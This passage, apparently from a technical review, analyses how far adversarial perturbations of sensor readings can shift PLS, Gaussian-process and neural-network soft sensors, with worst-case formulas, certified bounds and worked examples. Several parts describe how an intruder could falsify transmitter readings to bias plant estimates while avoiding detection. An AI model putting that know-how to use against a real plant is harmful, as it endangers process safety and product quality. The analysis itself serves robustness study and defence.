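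Running PGD from several random starts in both directions and keeping the largest shift tightens the lower bound on the worst-case shift. The result is still a lower bound for a neural network, but for a linear soft sensor one FGSM step gives the exact worst case. Comparing the two models by attack alone can therefore understate only the network's sensitivity.

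## What theory says about PLS and other linear soft sensors

The input gradient of a linear soft sensor is its regression vector *b* at every operating point. An engineer can therefore calculate the largest shift in the estimate for a given perturbation size from the fitted coefficients, without running an attack. The size of those coefficients depends on the fitting method, and PLS has a reputation for robustness largely because it keeps them small.

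### The exact worst case

For a linear model, the first-order formula has no remainder:

$$f(x+\delta)-f(x)=b^{\top}\delta,\qquad \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\lvert b^{\top}\delta\rvert=\varepsilon\lVert b\rVert_1$$

One FGSM step on the estimate reaches this maximum. Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, prove the matching result for the error. If the attacker knows the laboratory value and has a budget in the Lp norm, the largest squared error on one sample is

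$$\big(\lvert y-f(x)\rvert+\varepsilon\lVert b\rVert_q\big)^2,\qquad \tfrac1p+\tfrac1q=1$$

Such an attack raises every absolute error, and therefore the MAE, by exactly ε‖b‖_q. Ribeiro and Schön show that the mean squared error under attack is between one and two times *R* + ε²‖b‖_q², where *R* is the mean squared error on clean inputs.

The shift does not depend on the readings *x*, so the same perturbation is optimal at every moment, and an attacker could simply add a fixed offset to each transmitter. With an L-infinity budget, the attacker needs to know only the sign of each coefficient. Process knowledge may supply some of the signs. For example, more hydrogen raises the melt index. A transfer attack from a substitute model with the right signs is therefore as strong as a white-box attack.

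The shift is constant only in the units of the model's output. If a model predicts the base-10 logarithm of the melt index, a shift of 0.05 raises the predicted index by 0.37 g/10 min for a product with an index of 3 and by 3.7 g/10 min for one with an index of 30.

The result also assumes that the coefficients stay fixed. Tanzilli, Strani and colleagues (2025), in *Locally-weighted-RoBoost-PLS*, studied a plant that makes nine grades of the plastic ABS, where the relationships between variables are nonlinear. One method they tested fits a new PLS model to the most similar past samples for each set of readings. A perturbation then also affects which samples the method selects and how it weights them, so the regression vector can change during the attack.

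### Random noise and chosen perturbations

Suppose every input carries independent noise with standard deviation σ. The contributions to the estimate partly cancel, and the estimate varies with standard deviation

$$\sigma\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i b_i^2}=\sigma\lVert b\rVert_2$$

An L-infinity attacker chooses the sign of each input's perturbation so that the contributions add up instead of cancelling, which shifts the prediction by ε‖b‖₁. If each input instead moves up or down by ε independently and with equal probability, the shift has a standard deviation of ε‖b‖₂. The attacker's advantage over a random perturbation of the same size is therefore ‖b‖₁/‖b‖₂. This ratio is 1 if the model uses a single input and reaches its maximum of √d, for *d* inputs, if all coefficients have equal magnitude. The maximum is 2.8 for eight inputs and 10.9 for the ABS plant's 118 process sensors.

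Adding sensors helps against noise much more than against attacks. If a model averages *d* equally good thermometers, each has a coefficient of 1/d. The L2 norm of the coefficients is 1/√d, so the noise averages out, but the L1 norm stays at 1. An attacker who can change every reading by up to ε can therefore still shift the estimate by ε, while one who controls a single thermometer can shift it by only ε/d.

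Ribeiro and Schön give an example in which adding inputs makes the attack more damaging. The quality variable has a weak effect on each of *m* inputs, and each input has its own noise. The best linear model gives every input a coefficient of 1/√m. Its mean squared error on clean data is 1/m, and its coefficients have an L2 norm of 1 but an L1 norm of √m. As the number of inputs grows, the clean error approaches zero, while the shift an attacker can cause in the prediction grows without limit. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier linear examples as evidence against the idea that nonlinearity makes deep networks vulnerable.

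The growth in this example comes from the scaling. Ribeiro and Schön make each input smaller as *m* increases, which keeps the length of the input vector constant, but they leave the budget the same. Autoscaling the same inputs gives an L1 norm of √2 for any *m* and an L2 norm of √(2/m). With autoscaled inputs, extra sensors in a plant of this kind would reduce the effect of noise but leave the worst-case shift unchanged.

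### How PLS chooses its coefficients

Ordinary least squares (OLS) picks the coefficients with the smallest squared error on the training data. PLS approaches the same solution in stages. Tanzilli and colleagues describe the standard algorithm, which simplifies for a single quality variable to these steps:

1. Compute the covariance of each centred input with the quality variable. Scaled to unit length, these covariances are the weights of the first latent variable.
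2. Calculate the latent variable for every training sample and regress the quality variable on it.
3. Subtract from the inputs and from the quality variable the part that the latent variable accounts for.
4. Repeat with what remains until there are *A* latent variables.
5. Combine the results into one regression vector, b = W(PᵀW)⁻¹q.

Here *W* holds the weights, *P* the coefficients that reproduce the inputs from the latent variables, and *q* the regression coefficients from step 2. Wold and Dunn, who proposed PLS as a remedy for collinearity, noted that it is equivalent to the conjugate gradient method, an iterative way of solving the least-squares equations. Each latent variable corresponds to one iteration, so using few latent variables means stopping the solver early.

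Krämer, in *On the shrinkage behavior of partial least squares regression*, shows how early stopping affects the coefficients. The matrix *C* = XᵀX contains the inner products among the centred inputs, and the vector *s* = Xᵀy contains their inner products with the quality variable. PLS with *A* latent variables is least squares with the coefficients *b* restricted to linear combinations of *s*, *Cs*, *C²s*, …, *C*ᴬ⁻¹*s*. Multiplying by *C* gives more weight to the directions in which the inputs vary most.

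The effect is easiest to see along the principal directions of the data, which are the eigenvectors of *C*. The eigenvalue λᵢ measures how much the inputs vary in direction *i*. Errors in the laboratory values, with variance σ_y², give the OLS coefficient in that direction a variance of σ_y²/λᵢ. The coefficient is therefore very uncertain where the plant hardly varies. PLS multiplies the OLS coefficient in each direction by a shrinkage factor

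$$f_i = 1-\prod_{j=1}^{A}\Big(1-\frac{\lambda_i}{\mu_j}\Big)$$

where the numbers μ depend on the data and lie within the range of the eigenvalues. With one latent variable, the factor is simply λᵢ/μ, and μ is a weighted average of the eigenvalues. A direction with a thousandth of the average variation keeps a thousandth of its OLS coefficient.

The same formula gives a factor above 1 to any direction that varies more than average, so PLS does not shrink everything. It does shrink the vector as a whole. De Jong (1995), in *PLS shrinks*, proved algebraically that the PLS regression vector is no longer than the OLS vector or than a PLS vector with more latent variables. Goutis (1996), in *Partial least squares algorithm yields shrinkage estimators*, gave a geometric proof that PLS shrinks the OLS estimates. In symbols,

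$$\lVert b^{(1)}\rVert_2\le\lVert b^{(2)}\rVert_2\le\dots\le\lVert b_{\text{OLS}}\rVert_2$$

When *A* is large enough, PLS reproduces OLS exactly and the protection disappears. This never requires more latent variables than there are inputs.

### Two thermometers that read alike

Suppose two thermometers measure the same temperature, and each autoscaled reading includes independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The readings then have a correlation of 0.9999. A model with coefficients (0.5, 0.5) estimates the quality variable from their average. A model with coefficients (3, −2) gives almost the same estimates, because its coefficients also sum to 1. The two estimates differ by 2.5 times the difference between the readings, typically 0.035.

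OLS could easily return the second model by chance. Suppose there are 100 laboratory samples, each with an error of 0.3 standard deviations. By Krämer's variance formula, the standard error is about 0.02 for the coefficient of the sum of the readings and 3 for the coefficient of their difference. If the true coefficients were (0.5, 0.5), the true coefficient in the difference direction would be zero. The model (3, −2) has a coefficient of 3.5 in that direction, which is just over one standard error away.

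The table compares the shifts for noise and budgets of size 0.01. It also includes a model that uses only the first thermometer.

| Coefficients | Independent noise (standard deviation of shift) | L-infinity attack on both | Attack on the first only | Covariance-weighted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| (1, 0) | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| (3, −2) | 0.036 | 0.050 | 0.030 | 0.010 |

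The attack on the model with coefficients (3, −2) raises the first thermometer's reading and lowers the second's, and it moves the estimate five times as far as the attack on the model that averages the two readings. PLS with one latent variable avoids this problem, returning coefficients of 0.5001 and 0.4999 even on data whose OLS solution is exactly (3, −2). With a second latent variable, PLS returns (3, −2).

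The exact maximum shift has to be calculated from the combined regression vector, because bounding the shift one latent variable at a time gives a looser limit. *A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (2026) shows that a perturbation can move one latent variable by at most the budget times the dual norm of its weights, which is the L1 norm for an L-infinity budget. Adding these limits for the two latent variables behind (3, −2) gives about 0.06, but the true maximum is 0.05 because the perturbation that moves the sum most leaves the difference unchanged, and vice versa.

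PLS loses its advantage entirely under a covariance-weighted budget, shown in the last column of the table. The worst-case shift of a linear model is then ε√(bᵀΣb), where the square root is the standard deviation of the model's estimates in normal operation. Any two linear models that give nearly the same estimates on normal data therefore have nearly the same worst-case shift. Shrinkage protects against perturbations that break the usual correlations, but a plant may be able to detect those anyway.

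At a budget of 0.05, the attack on (3, −2) shifts the estimate by 0.25, but it moves the two thermometer readings 0.10 apart, seven times their normal scatter. The attack on (0.5, 0.5) shifts the estimate by only 0.05, but it raises both readings together, exactly as a real rise in temperature would. The PLS model therefore reduces the error an attack can cause but makes the attack harder to detect.

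Coefficients this extreme require nearly identical inputs or very few samples. At a correlation of 0.97, the estimates from the models (0.5, 0.5) and (3, −2) would typically differ by 0.6, and the standard error in the difference direction would fall from 3 to 0.17. A hundred samples would then be enough to rule out one of the models. But real plants have more inputs, and more directions in which those inputs hardly vary.

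### Sensitivity figures in chemometrics

Chemometricians were reading noise sensitivity from the regression vector long before anyone attacked a neural network. Their usual problem is to measure one substance, the analyte, from a spectrum in which other substances overlap with it. Lorber, Faber and Kowalski (1997), in *Net Analyte Signal Calculation in Multivariate Calibration*, split the analyte's spectrum into a part that the other substances could also produce and a remainder that is unique to it. Only the remainder, the net analyte signal, is useful for measurement. If *s\** is the net signal for one unit of concentration, then

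$$b=\frac{s^*}{\lVert s^*\rVert_2^2},\qquad \lVert s^*\rVert_2=\frac{1}{\lVert b\rVert_2}$$

Chemometricians call the second quantity the sensitivity. The term can mislead here, because a method with high sensitivity in this sense has a short regression vector and passes on little noise. The trade magazine Spectroscopy (2025) still presents sensitivity as a standard performance measure.

*Uncertainty estimation and figures of merit for multivariate calibration*, an IUPAC technical report by Olivieri, Faber and colleagues (2006), gives an example in which an analyte produces signals of 2.5 and 4.2 at two wavelengths and an interfering substance produces 2.8 and 1.1. The regression vector (−0.12, 0.31) gives approximately 1 for one unit of the analyte and approximately 0 for the interfering substance. Its L2 norm is 0.33, and the sensitivity is the reciprocal of that norm, 3.0. The analyte's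 full signal has a length of 4.9, so the overlap with the interfering substance removes 39% of it.

Without the interference, the coefficients could be (0.10, 0.18). The overlap raises the L2 norm by 62% and the L1 norm by 53%, from 0.28 to 0.43. A perturbation within an L-infinity budget of 0.1 signal units can then shift the estimated concentration by up to 0.043 instead of 0.028. Unlike the thermometer coefficients (3, −2), which were an accident of the fit, these larger coefficients are necessary. The negative one cancels the interference, and shrinking it would increase the clean error whenever the interfering substance varied.

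Lorber and colleagues apply their figures to a model that estimates the protein content of wheat from near-infrared reflectance at six wavelengths. They fitted the model to 24 samples and tested it on 26, using principal component regression, a relative of PLS that regresses on the directions of greatest variation. They report very similar results with PLS. They call protein in wheat an easy application, even though the net signal was less than 2.5% of the measured signal in every sample, which implies that the model magnifies relative errors more than forty times.

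Their sample-by-sample results can be used to estimate the effect of a perturbation in percentage points of protein. For samples well away from the average, dividing the estimate's distance from the average by the net signal's share of the total gives nearly the same number, as it should for a linear model. This ratio implies that a perturbation 1% as long as the measured signal, aimed along the regression vector, would shift the estimate by about two percentage points. The model's typical error on clean samples was only 0.29 points, leaving out one extreme outlier, so a linear model can have a low clean error and still be very sensitive to small perturbations.

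These figures use the L2 norm, which suits independent noise and L2 attacks. For an L-infinity attack, the equivalent is the L1 norm. The attacker's advantage over random noise is at most 2.4 with six wavelengths, but it can be much larger for a full spectrum with hundreds of wavelengths.

### How robust PLS is

The "robustness" of PLS often means different things. *Observation-Specific Uncertainty Modeling for Latent-Variable Regression in High-Dimensional Analytical Data* (2026) credits PLS with robust performance on collinear data where OLS struggles. *Robust Partial Least Squares Using Low Rank and Sparse Decomposition* (2024) describes its "extreme sensitivity to outliers", and Tanzilli and colleagues warn that outliers in the training data can badly damage its estimates. These claims can both be true, since collinearity makes OLS coefficients unstable and a few bad training samples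 can distort the covariances PLS depends on. Neither claim directly concerns false readings that reach a trained model.

For PLS soft sensors, the number of latent variables matters most. It is usually chosen by cross-validation, which minimises the clean error, and that error may barely change even when the coefficients change a lot. In the thermometer example, replacing (0.5, 0.5) with (3, −2) changes the squared error by an average of about 0.001, compared with 0.09 from laboratory error alone, but the worst-case shift rises fivefold. When several models have almost the same validation error, the one with the fewest latent variables has the shortest regression vector. Lorber and colleagues chose four components for the wheat model because adding more reduced its error only marginally.

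The shrinkage theorems concern the L2 norm, so the shortest coefficient vector is not always the safest against an L-infinity attack. Suppose a quality variable depends on only one of ten autoscaled inputs, with a coefficient of 1. The other nine each have a correlation of 0.3 with that input and are otherwise unrelated. With plentiful data, OLS finds the single coefficient, so its L1 and L2 norms are both 1. PLS with one latent variable gives the first input a coefficient of 0.45 and each of the others 0.14. The L2 norm falls to 0.61, so noise has 39% less effect than under OLS, but the L1 norm rises to 1.67, so an L-infinity attack has 67% more effect. In this example, adding a second latent variable restores the OLS solution and makes the model less vulnerable to the attack.

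An intruder with access to only some of the transmitters may also do better against PLS than against OLS. In the same example, falsifying one of the nine irrelevant inputs has no effect on the OLS model but changes the PLS estimate. *The geometry of PLS shrinkages* (Foschi, 2025) shows that PLS can greatly enlarge the coefficient in a principal direction compared with OLS, even though the whole coefficient vector is shorter. These expansions depend on the laboratory values as well as the inputs, so the correlations among the inputs are not enough to predict them.

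Unlike OLS, PLS gives estimates that depend on how the inputs are scaled. If an input's scaled values shrink to a third, OLS triples its coefficient and gives the same estimates. The first PLS latent variable weights inputs by their covariance with the output, so that input's coefficient falls to a third relative to the others. Under min-max scaling, the suspect 0 °C minimum in the debutanizer's temperature record would shrink the scaled temperatures by this factor. Keeping the zero in the scaling range would triple the temperature's contribution to the worst-case shift in an OLS model's estimate. In a PLS model with one latent variable, its contribution would fall to a third relative to the other inputs.

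Other linear methods control the coefficients more directly. Ridge regression penalizes their squared L2 norm, and the lasso penalizes their L1 norm. Ribeiro and colleagues compared both methods with adversarial training, which fits a model to the worst perturbations of its training data. On data from 442 diabetes patients with ten inputs, training against L-infinity attacks gave almost the same coefficients as the lasso over a wide range of budgets, and training against L2 attacks resembled ridge regression. PLS has no explicit penalty on either norm, so an engineer who wants a guaranteed limit on the L-infinity shift has to calculate ‖b‖₁ for each candidate number of latent variables.

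## What theory says about Gaussian-process soft sensors

The input gradient of a Gaussian-process soft sensor changes with the readings, so no single regression vector describes the sensor. A short formula gives the gradient at any point, which makes a white-box attack as easy as on a neural network. The geometric argument for robustness is that if the training readings all lie in a subspace, a small move out of it hardly changes the estimate. This result is exact for one popular kernel, but real plants usually don't meet its conditions.

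### The input gradient

Differentiating the weighted sum of kernel functions behind the estimate, which is also called the posterior mean, gives for the squared-exponential kernel

$$\nabla f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i\,k(x,x_i)\,\frac{x_i-x}{\ell^2}$$

The weights α do not depend on *x*, so an attacker computes them once. With 500 training samples and eight inputs, each gradient then takes a few thousand multiplications. FGSM and PGD work unchanged, but the attacker needs the training readings because they are part of the model.

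Each term is steepest one length scale from its training reading, where its slope is 0.61s²|α|/ℓ. Far from all the training data, every term approaches zero and the estimate returns to the average. Unlike with a linear model, the shift an attacker can cause in a Gaussian process with this kernel is therefore bounded, even with no limit on the size of the perturbation.

### A bound from the kernel norm

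Every kernel defines a space of functions, and each function in that space has a norm that measures how much it varies. For the trained model, the squared norm of *h(x) = f(x) − ȳ* is

$$\lVert h\rVert_k^2=\alpha^{\top}K\alpha$$

In this space, evaluating a function at *x* is the same as taking its inner product with the kernel function centred at *x*. The estimate shift is therefore the inner product of *h* with the difference between two kernel functions, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits it:

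$$\lvert f(x+\delta)-f(x)\rvert\le\lVert h\rVert_k\,d_k(x,x+\delta)$$

$$d_k(x,x')=\sqrt{k(x,x)-2k(x,x')+k(x',x')}$$

*High-Dimensional Function Approximation* (2017) gives this proof in one line, and *Lipschitz and Hölder Continuity in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2023) proves the same bound for any kernel. The quantity *d_k* is the kernel distance. For the squared-exponential kernel it is

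$$d_k=s\sqrt{2\big(1-e^{-\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2/2\ell^2}\big)}\le\frac{s\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\ell}$$

so the shift is at most s‖h‖ₖ‖δ‖₂/ℓ. An L-infinity budget on *d* inputs allows ‖δ‖₂ to reach ε√d.

The length scale appears directly in this bound, but it also affects the norm, as do the noise level and the data. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) restates a long-known equivalence that explains how. The posterior mean is the function that minimises

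$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i-\bar y-h(x_i)\big)^2+\sigma^2\lVert h\rVert_k^2$$

A larger noise variance σ² penalises the norm more heavily and gives a flatter function. The formula for α implies that the norm never exceeds ‖y − ȳ‖₂/2σ, but this bound is too loose to be useful. With 100 autoscaled laboratory values, σ = 0.3, s = ℓ = 1 and eight inputs, it allows a shift of more than two standard deviations for a budget of 0.05. It is better to compute αᵀKα for the fitted model.

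Two training samples are enough to show how the three factors interact. Suppose their readings are 0.1 apart, and one laboratory value is 0.2 above the average and the other 0.2 below. The table gives the slope of the estimate halfway between them, with s = 1.

| Length scale | No noise assumed | σ = 0.3, one analysis at each reading | σ = 0.3, ten analyses at each reading with the same averages |
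|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 0.72 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 0.21 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 0.055 | 0.49 |

A model that assumes no noise must pass through both values, so its slope is 4 whatever the length scale. If the model allows for a laboratory error of 0.3, it treats most of the difference as scatter, and a longer length scale flattens the slope further. Denser data raise the slope again if the difference persists, because ten analyses that average 0.2 above the mean are much stronger evidence of a real difference than one. If the difference were only laboratory error, more analyses would shrink it, and the slope would fall towards zero. Dense data therefore bring the model closer to the plant's true sensitivity, which may be high or low.

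In this example, the kernel-norm bound is almost exact for a small move along the line between the two readings. Because the bound depends only on the perturbation's length, it allows the same shift for an equally long move at right angles to that line, even though such a move from the halfway point would not change the estimate.

In *Robustness Bounds on the Successful Adversarial Examples*, Maeshima and Otsuka (2024) derive a related limit for classifiers, on the probability that an attack succeeds. They derive it from the closest pair of training samples with different labels, and it changes with the kernel's parameters. Their proof assumes that the other training samples have little effect on the prediction near that pair. In their tests on photographs, the limit failed for some points, which they attribute to setting that effect to zero in the calculation.

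### A linear kernel gives ridge regression

With the kernel k(x, x′) = s²xᵀx′, the weighted sum collapses into one regression vector:

$$b=s^2\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i x_i=\Big(X^{\top}X+\frac{\sigma^2}{s^2}I\Big)^{-1}X^{\top}(y-\bar y)$$

With a linear kernel, a Gaussian process makes the same mean predictions as ridge regression with a penalty of σ²/s², where σ² is the noise variance and s² is the prior variance of the weights. The exact worst-case formulas for linear models therefore apply. Along an eigenvector of XᵀX with eigenvalue λ, where X is the matrix of training readings, the model keeps a fraction λ/(λ + σ²/s²) of the ordinary least squares coefficient. A squared-exponential kernel also gives a nearly linear model if its length scale is much larger than the spread of the readings.

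The two thermometers with OLS coefficients of (3, −2) show how much the result depends on the assumed noise. The eigenvalue is about 200 for the sum of the readings and 0.01 for their difference. With s = 1 and σ set to the true laboratory error of 0.3, the linear-kernel model keeps nearly all of the OLS solution's component along the sum but only a tenth of its component along the difference, which gives coefficients of (0.75, 0.25). At a budget of 0.05, the worst-case shift falls from 0.25 under OLS to 0.05, the same as for the model that averages the two readings.

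If the fitted σ is 0.03 instead, the model keeps 92% of the difference component. Its coefficients are then (2.79, −1.79) and the worst-case shift is 0.23, so nearly all of the protection disappears. Modellers often choose σ, *s* and ℓ by maximum likelihood, which picks the values that make the training data most probable but does not limit the model's sensitivity to an attack.

### Moves at right angles to the data

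Suppose that all the training readings lie in a subspace, and that the true reading *x* does too. Let the attacker move it by a vector of length *v* at right angles to the subspace. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance to every training reading grows by the same amount, v²:

$$\lVert x+\delta-x_i\rVert_2^2=\lVert x-x_i\rVert_2^2+v^2$$

The squared-exponential kernel turns this added distance into a common factor, which comes out of the sum:

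$$f(x+\delta)-\bar y=e^{-v^2/2\ell^2}\,\big(f(x)-\bar y\big)$$

The first-order effect is zero, because the factor's derivative is zero at v = 0. A move of a tenth of a length scale reduces the estimate's distance from the average by 0.5%, a move of half a length scale by 12%, and a move of a full length scale by 39%. If the laboratory values average zero (a zero-mean process), the estimate itself changes by the same percentages.

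The attacker also cannot choose the direction of this shift, because the estimate always moves towards the average. The shift could still hide off-specification product, but it could not make a normal batch look abnormal. The formula holds for moves of any length, so this result does not come from gradient masking, and no other attack method could shift the estimate further with the same move.

The effect can still add up when there are many inputs. With ε = 0.05 and a length scale of 1, a perturbation of 13 inputs has a length of at most 0.18 and changes the deviation from the average by no more than 1.6%. For the 118 sensors of the ABS plant, the maximum length is 0.54 and the change can reach 14%. Longer length scales, which are common in models with many inputs, would reduce the change.

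*On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2025) proves the first-order result more generally. Its theorem covers zero-mean processes with kernels that depend on the distance between two readings or on their inner product, for any number of training samples and any noise variance. As printed, the theorem also includes distances that use powers other than the square, but the cancellation generally fails for those. If the data lie along the direction (1, 2), for example, a kernel built on fourth powers has a nonzero slope in the perpendicular direction (2, −1).

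A PLS model has the same protection, because its regression vector is a combination of the training readings and so lies in their subspace. A move at right angles to that subspace does not change its prediction at all. The result therefore does not favour Gaussian processes over PLS. It also does not imply protection against moves within the subspace, such as raising both thermometers together, because an accurate soft sensor has to respond to those.

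### What breaks the result

Many Gaussian processes have a separate length scale for each input, so that irrelevant inputs can have little influence. This changes which directions count as perpendicular to the training data. Suppose two thermometers always agree in the training data, but the fitted length scales are 0.5 for the first and 5 for the second. Raising the first by 0.05 and lowering the second by 0.05 is a perpendicular move in the ordinary sense, but to first order it has the same effect on the prediction as raising both by 0.049. The model depends almost entirely on the first thermometer, so an intruder who controls only that one can produce 99% of the shift available from controlling both. Kernels with separate length scales do not meet the conditions set by Bortolussi and colleagues, who call those conditions relatively mild and say that most kernels in practical use meet them.

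Short length scales cause a second problem. Raising one thermometer reading by 0.05 and lowering the other by the same amount moves the input a distance of 0.071. With a common length scale of 0.1, this reduces the deviation from the average by 22%, even though the first-order effect is still zero.

Some models use a learned kernel, which passes the readings through a neural network and applies a kernel to the network's outputs. Distances between those outputs need not follow distances between the readings. A perturbation at right angles to the data can therefore change the network's outputs in any direction and by any amount, and the network's sensitivity carries over to the model.

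**Noisy data.** Real readings never lie exactly in a subspace, because instrument noise adds a little variation in every direction. The model can fit chance patterns in that noise, as happened for the thermometers with σ = 0.03. A plant can be far from the ideal, as the study of a single polypropylene grade suggests. If its 13 variables were autoscaled, the eleven directions outside the two main combinations, which hold 14% of the variation, have an average standard deviation of about 0.4. With that study's 61 samples, s = 1 and σ = 0.3, a linear-kernel model would keep about 99% of the OLS coefficient in such a direction.

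The exact result also fails when the data are curved, because no single direction is then perpendicular to all the training readings. Bortolussi and colleagues expect it to hold approximately in many such cases, because with many kernels only nearby training readings affect the estimate much. A mean function can also remove the protection. If an engineer fits a linear trend by OLS and uses the Gaussian process only for the residuals, the trend's coefficients add their full sensitivity to the estimate.

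### Guarantees that cover every perturbation

A gradient attack gives only a lower bound on the worst-case shift, for Gaussian processes as for networks. Patanè, Blaas and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes*, compute limits that no perturbation within a given box of readings can exceed. For regression, they bound the posterior mean, so the result limits the estimate shift directly. To find the lowest possible estimate, the method does the following:

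1. For each training reading, find two simple functions that enclose the kernel's value everywhere in the box. For the squared-exponential kernel, both are linear in the squared distance.
2. Multiply by the weights α, using the lower function where the weight is positive and the upper one where it is negative, and add the results. The sum lies below the estimate everywhere in the box.
3. Find the minimum of this sum, which is a guaranteed lower limit. The model's estimate at any point in the box gives an upper limit on the true minimum.
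4. Split the box in half along one input and repeat for each half, until the two limits are as close as required.

The same procedure with the signs reversed gives the highest possible estimate. Patanè and colleagues prove that the limits converge to the true values in finitely many steps. Each bound on the mean takes little computation, and regression is much faster than classification because it needs no bound on the variance. The obstacle is the number of boxes, which in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Halving every input's range once gives 256 boxes for eight inputs and about 3 × 10³⁵ for 118.

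Their experiments use classifiers with two inputs in a synthetic problem, 11 features of spam emails, and about ten pixels of small images. A soft sensor with seven or eight inputs is within that range, so the method is probably practical for many plants, though the experiments do not test it on regression. Such guarantees are useful because gradient attacks can miss adversarial examples. At two of four test points, a gradient attack found none although they existed, and at a third it underestimated the worst case. Near one of the points, the gradient led away from the decision boundary.

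A trained Gaussian process describes a distribution of functions that are compatible with the data, and its estimate is only their mean. In *Robustness Guarantees for Bayesian Inference with Gaussian Processes*, Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2018) bound the probability that a function drawn from this distribution changes by more than δ somewhere in the box. Checking one point at a time would not be enough. In their illustration, ten independent points that are each safe with a probability of 85% have only a 20% probability of all being safe.

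They tested the bound on a regression problem with two inputs, 128 samples and a squared-exponential kernel. The quality variable was a noisy quadratic function of the inputs. They compared two points, allowing each input to change by 0.1. At the origin the estimate was nearly flat and the variance low, while at (3, 3) the estimate changed quickly and the variance was high. For thresholds δ up to 0.2, the bound on the probability was higher at (3, 3). To check the bound, they drew 10,000 functions and evaluated each at 2,025 points around the test point. The bound was closer to the sampled values at the origin than at (3, 3).

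Training time grows with the cube of the number of samples, and bounding the variance requires solving a convex optimisation problem whose size also grows with that number. The computation needed to refine the bounds grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Cardelli and colleagues report mixed results for defences that treat high predictive variance as a warning.

*Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) still describes adversarial guarantees for Gaussian processes as relatively underexplored.

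### Infinitely wide Bayesian networks

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set, and it averages the estimates of many networks drawn from that distribution. As its layers become infinitely wide, it becomes a Gaussian process, and the right-angle result then applies to that process too.

Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues first made the argument in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (2020). A network that fits the true function perfectly on the data can still have any gradient perpendicular to the data, because the data do not constrain it there. For each such network, another gives the same estimates on the data but has the opposite perpendicular gradient. If the distribution gives both the same weight, these gradients cancel in the average. Carbone and colleagues only conjectured that this happens. Bortolussi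 and colleagues later proved it using the Gaussian-process limit, for independent normal priors on the weights and data in a linear subspace.

Bortolussi and colleagues tested the idea on a regression problem with two inputs that were always equal. They trained a Bayesian network with one hidden layer of 512 units, an ordinary network of the same shape and the matching Gaussian process. On the data, the mean perpendicular gradient was zero for the Gaussian process, approximately zero for the Bayesian network and substantially larger for the ordinary network. Widening the hidden layer reduced the gradient for both networks, but much more slowly for the ordinary one.

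The argument has a gap when the target is a soft sensor. It relies on a perfect model having zero error on all inputs that resemble the data, which assumes that the true value changes with the readings. In an attack on a plant, only the readings change, so the entire shift in the estimate is error. Even an infinitely wide Bayesian network would be as exposed to plausible false readings as any other accurate model.

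The cancellation also requires the exact distribution over the weights, which is generally infeasible to compute for a network. It applies only to the average over that distribution, so individual networks drawn from it can still have large perpendicular gradients. A small but nonzero gradient also does not stop FGSM, which uses only the gradient's sign.

The main evidence that finite Bayesian networks are more robust to attack came from image classifiers, and re-examination did not support it. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) reported errors in the code behind the 2020 paper and an earlier version of its successor. The code averaged the gradients of the loss over the sampled networks instead of taking the gradient of the loss of their average prediction. Numerical overflow also set many gradients to zero. For networks trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the most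 accurate of the standard methods, the original work reported 97.0% accuracy under PGD on handwritten digits, which fell to 2.19% when the errors were corrected. In Feng and colleagues' own tests, Bayesian and ordinary networks did not differ significantly under attack.

Feng and colleagues do not dispute the theory for infinite width. The averaging error would not affect a direct attack on a soft sensor's estimate, because the gradient of the average estimate equals the average of the individual estimates' gradients. Vanishing gradients from numerical problems could still make a Bayesian soft sensor look robust when it is not.

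## What theory says about neural network soft sensors

A neural network's input gradient depends on the operating point, so the same perturbation budget can allow a tiny shift in the prediction at one set of readings and a large one at another. Limits on this shift can be computed that hold at every operating point, but tight limits take much more computation than loose ones. One reason to expect networks to be more sensitive than PLS is that their training starts from random weights, and some of that randomness can remain in the trained model when the inputs are collinear.

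### How the gradient forms

Write $z_l=W_lh_{l-1}+c_l$ for the weighted sums that enter layer *l*. By the chain rule, the input gradient of a network with *L* hidden layers is

$$\nabla f(x)=W_1^{\top}D_1W_2^{\top}D_2\cdots W_L^{\top}D_L\,w$$

where $D_l$ is a diagonal matrix of the slopes φ′ at $z_l$. The weights stay the same after training, so the readings affect the gradient only through these slopes. If φ sets negative values to zero, as in the rectified linear unit (ReLU), each slope is either 1 or 0. Units with a positive input are active and pass changes on, while the others block them. All readings that activate the same units share one gradient, and among those readings the network is a linear soft sensor with its own regression vector.

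A network with two inputs and two hidden units is enough to show this:

$$f(a,b)=\max(0,\,a+b)-\max(0,\,a+b-1)$$

When a + b is negative, neither unit is active and the gradient is (0, 0). When a + b is between 0 and 1, only the first unit is active and the gradient is (1, 1). Above 1, both units are active and their gradients cancel, so the gradient is (0, 0) again. With an L-infinity budget of 0.05, an attacker can shift the estimate by 0.1 when a + b is in the middle of the range from 0 to 1, but cannot shift it when a + b is far outside that range.

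However, a zero gradient does not guarantee safety. At a + b = −0.02, FGSM leaves the readings unchanged because the sign of a zero gradient is zero. Yet raising both inputs by 0.05 would bring their sum to 0.08 and raise the estimate from 0 to 0.08.

### The Lipschitz constant and the product bound

The Lipschitz constant of a soft sensor is the smallest number *K* for which

$$\lvert f(x)-f(x')\rvert\le K\lVert x-x'\rVert\quad\text{for every } x \text{ and } x'$$

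For a linear model, *K* is the norm of the regression vector. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a survey by Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), explains that for a network, *K* is the largest gradient norm at any operating point. The small network above has a constant of 1.41 in the L2 norm. For an L-infinity budget, the constant is the largest L1 norm of the gradient, which is 2 for this network.

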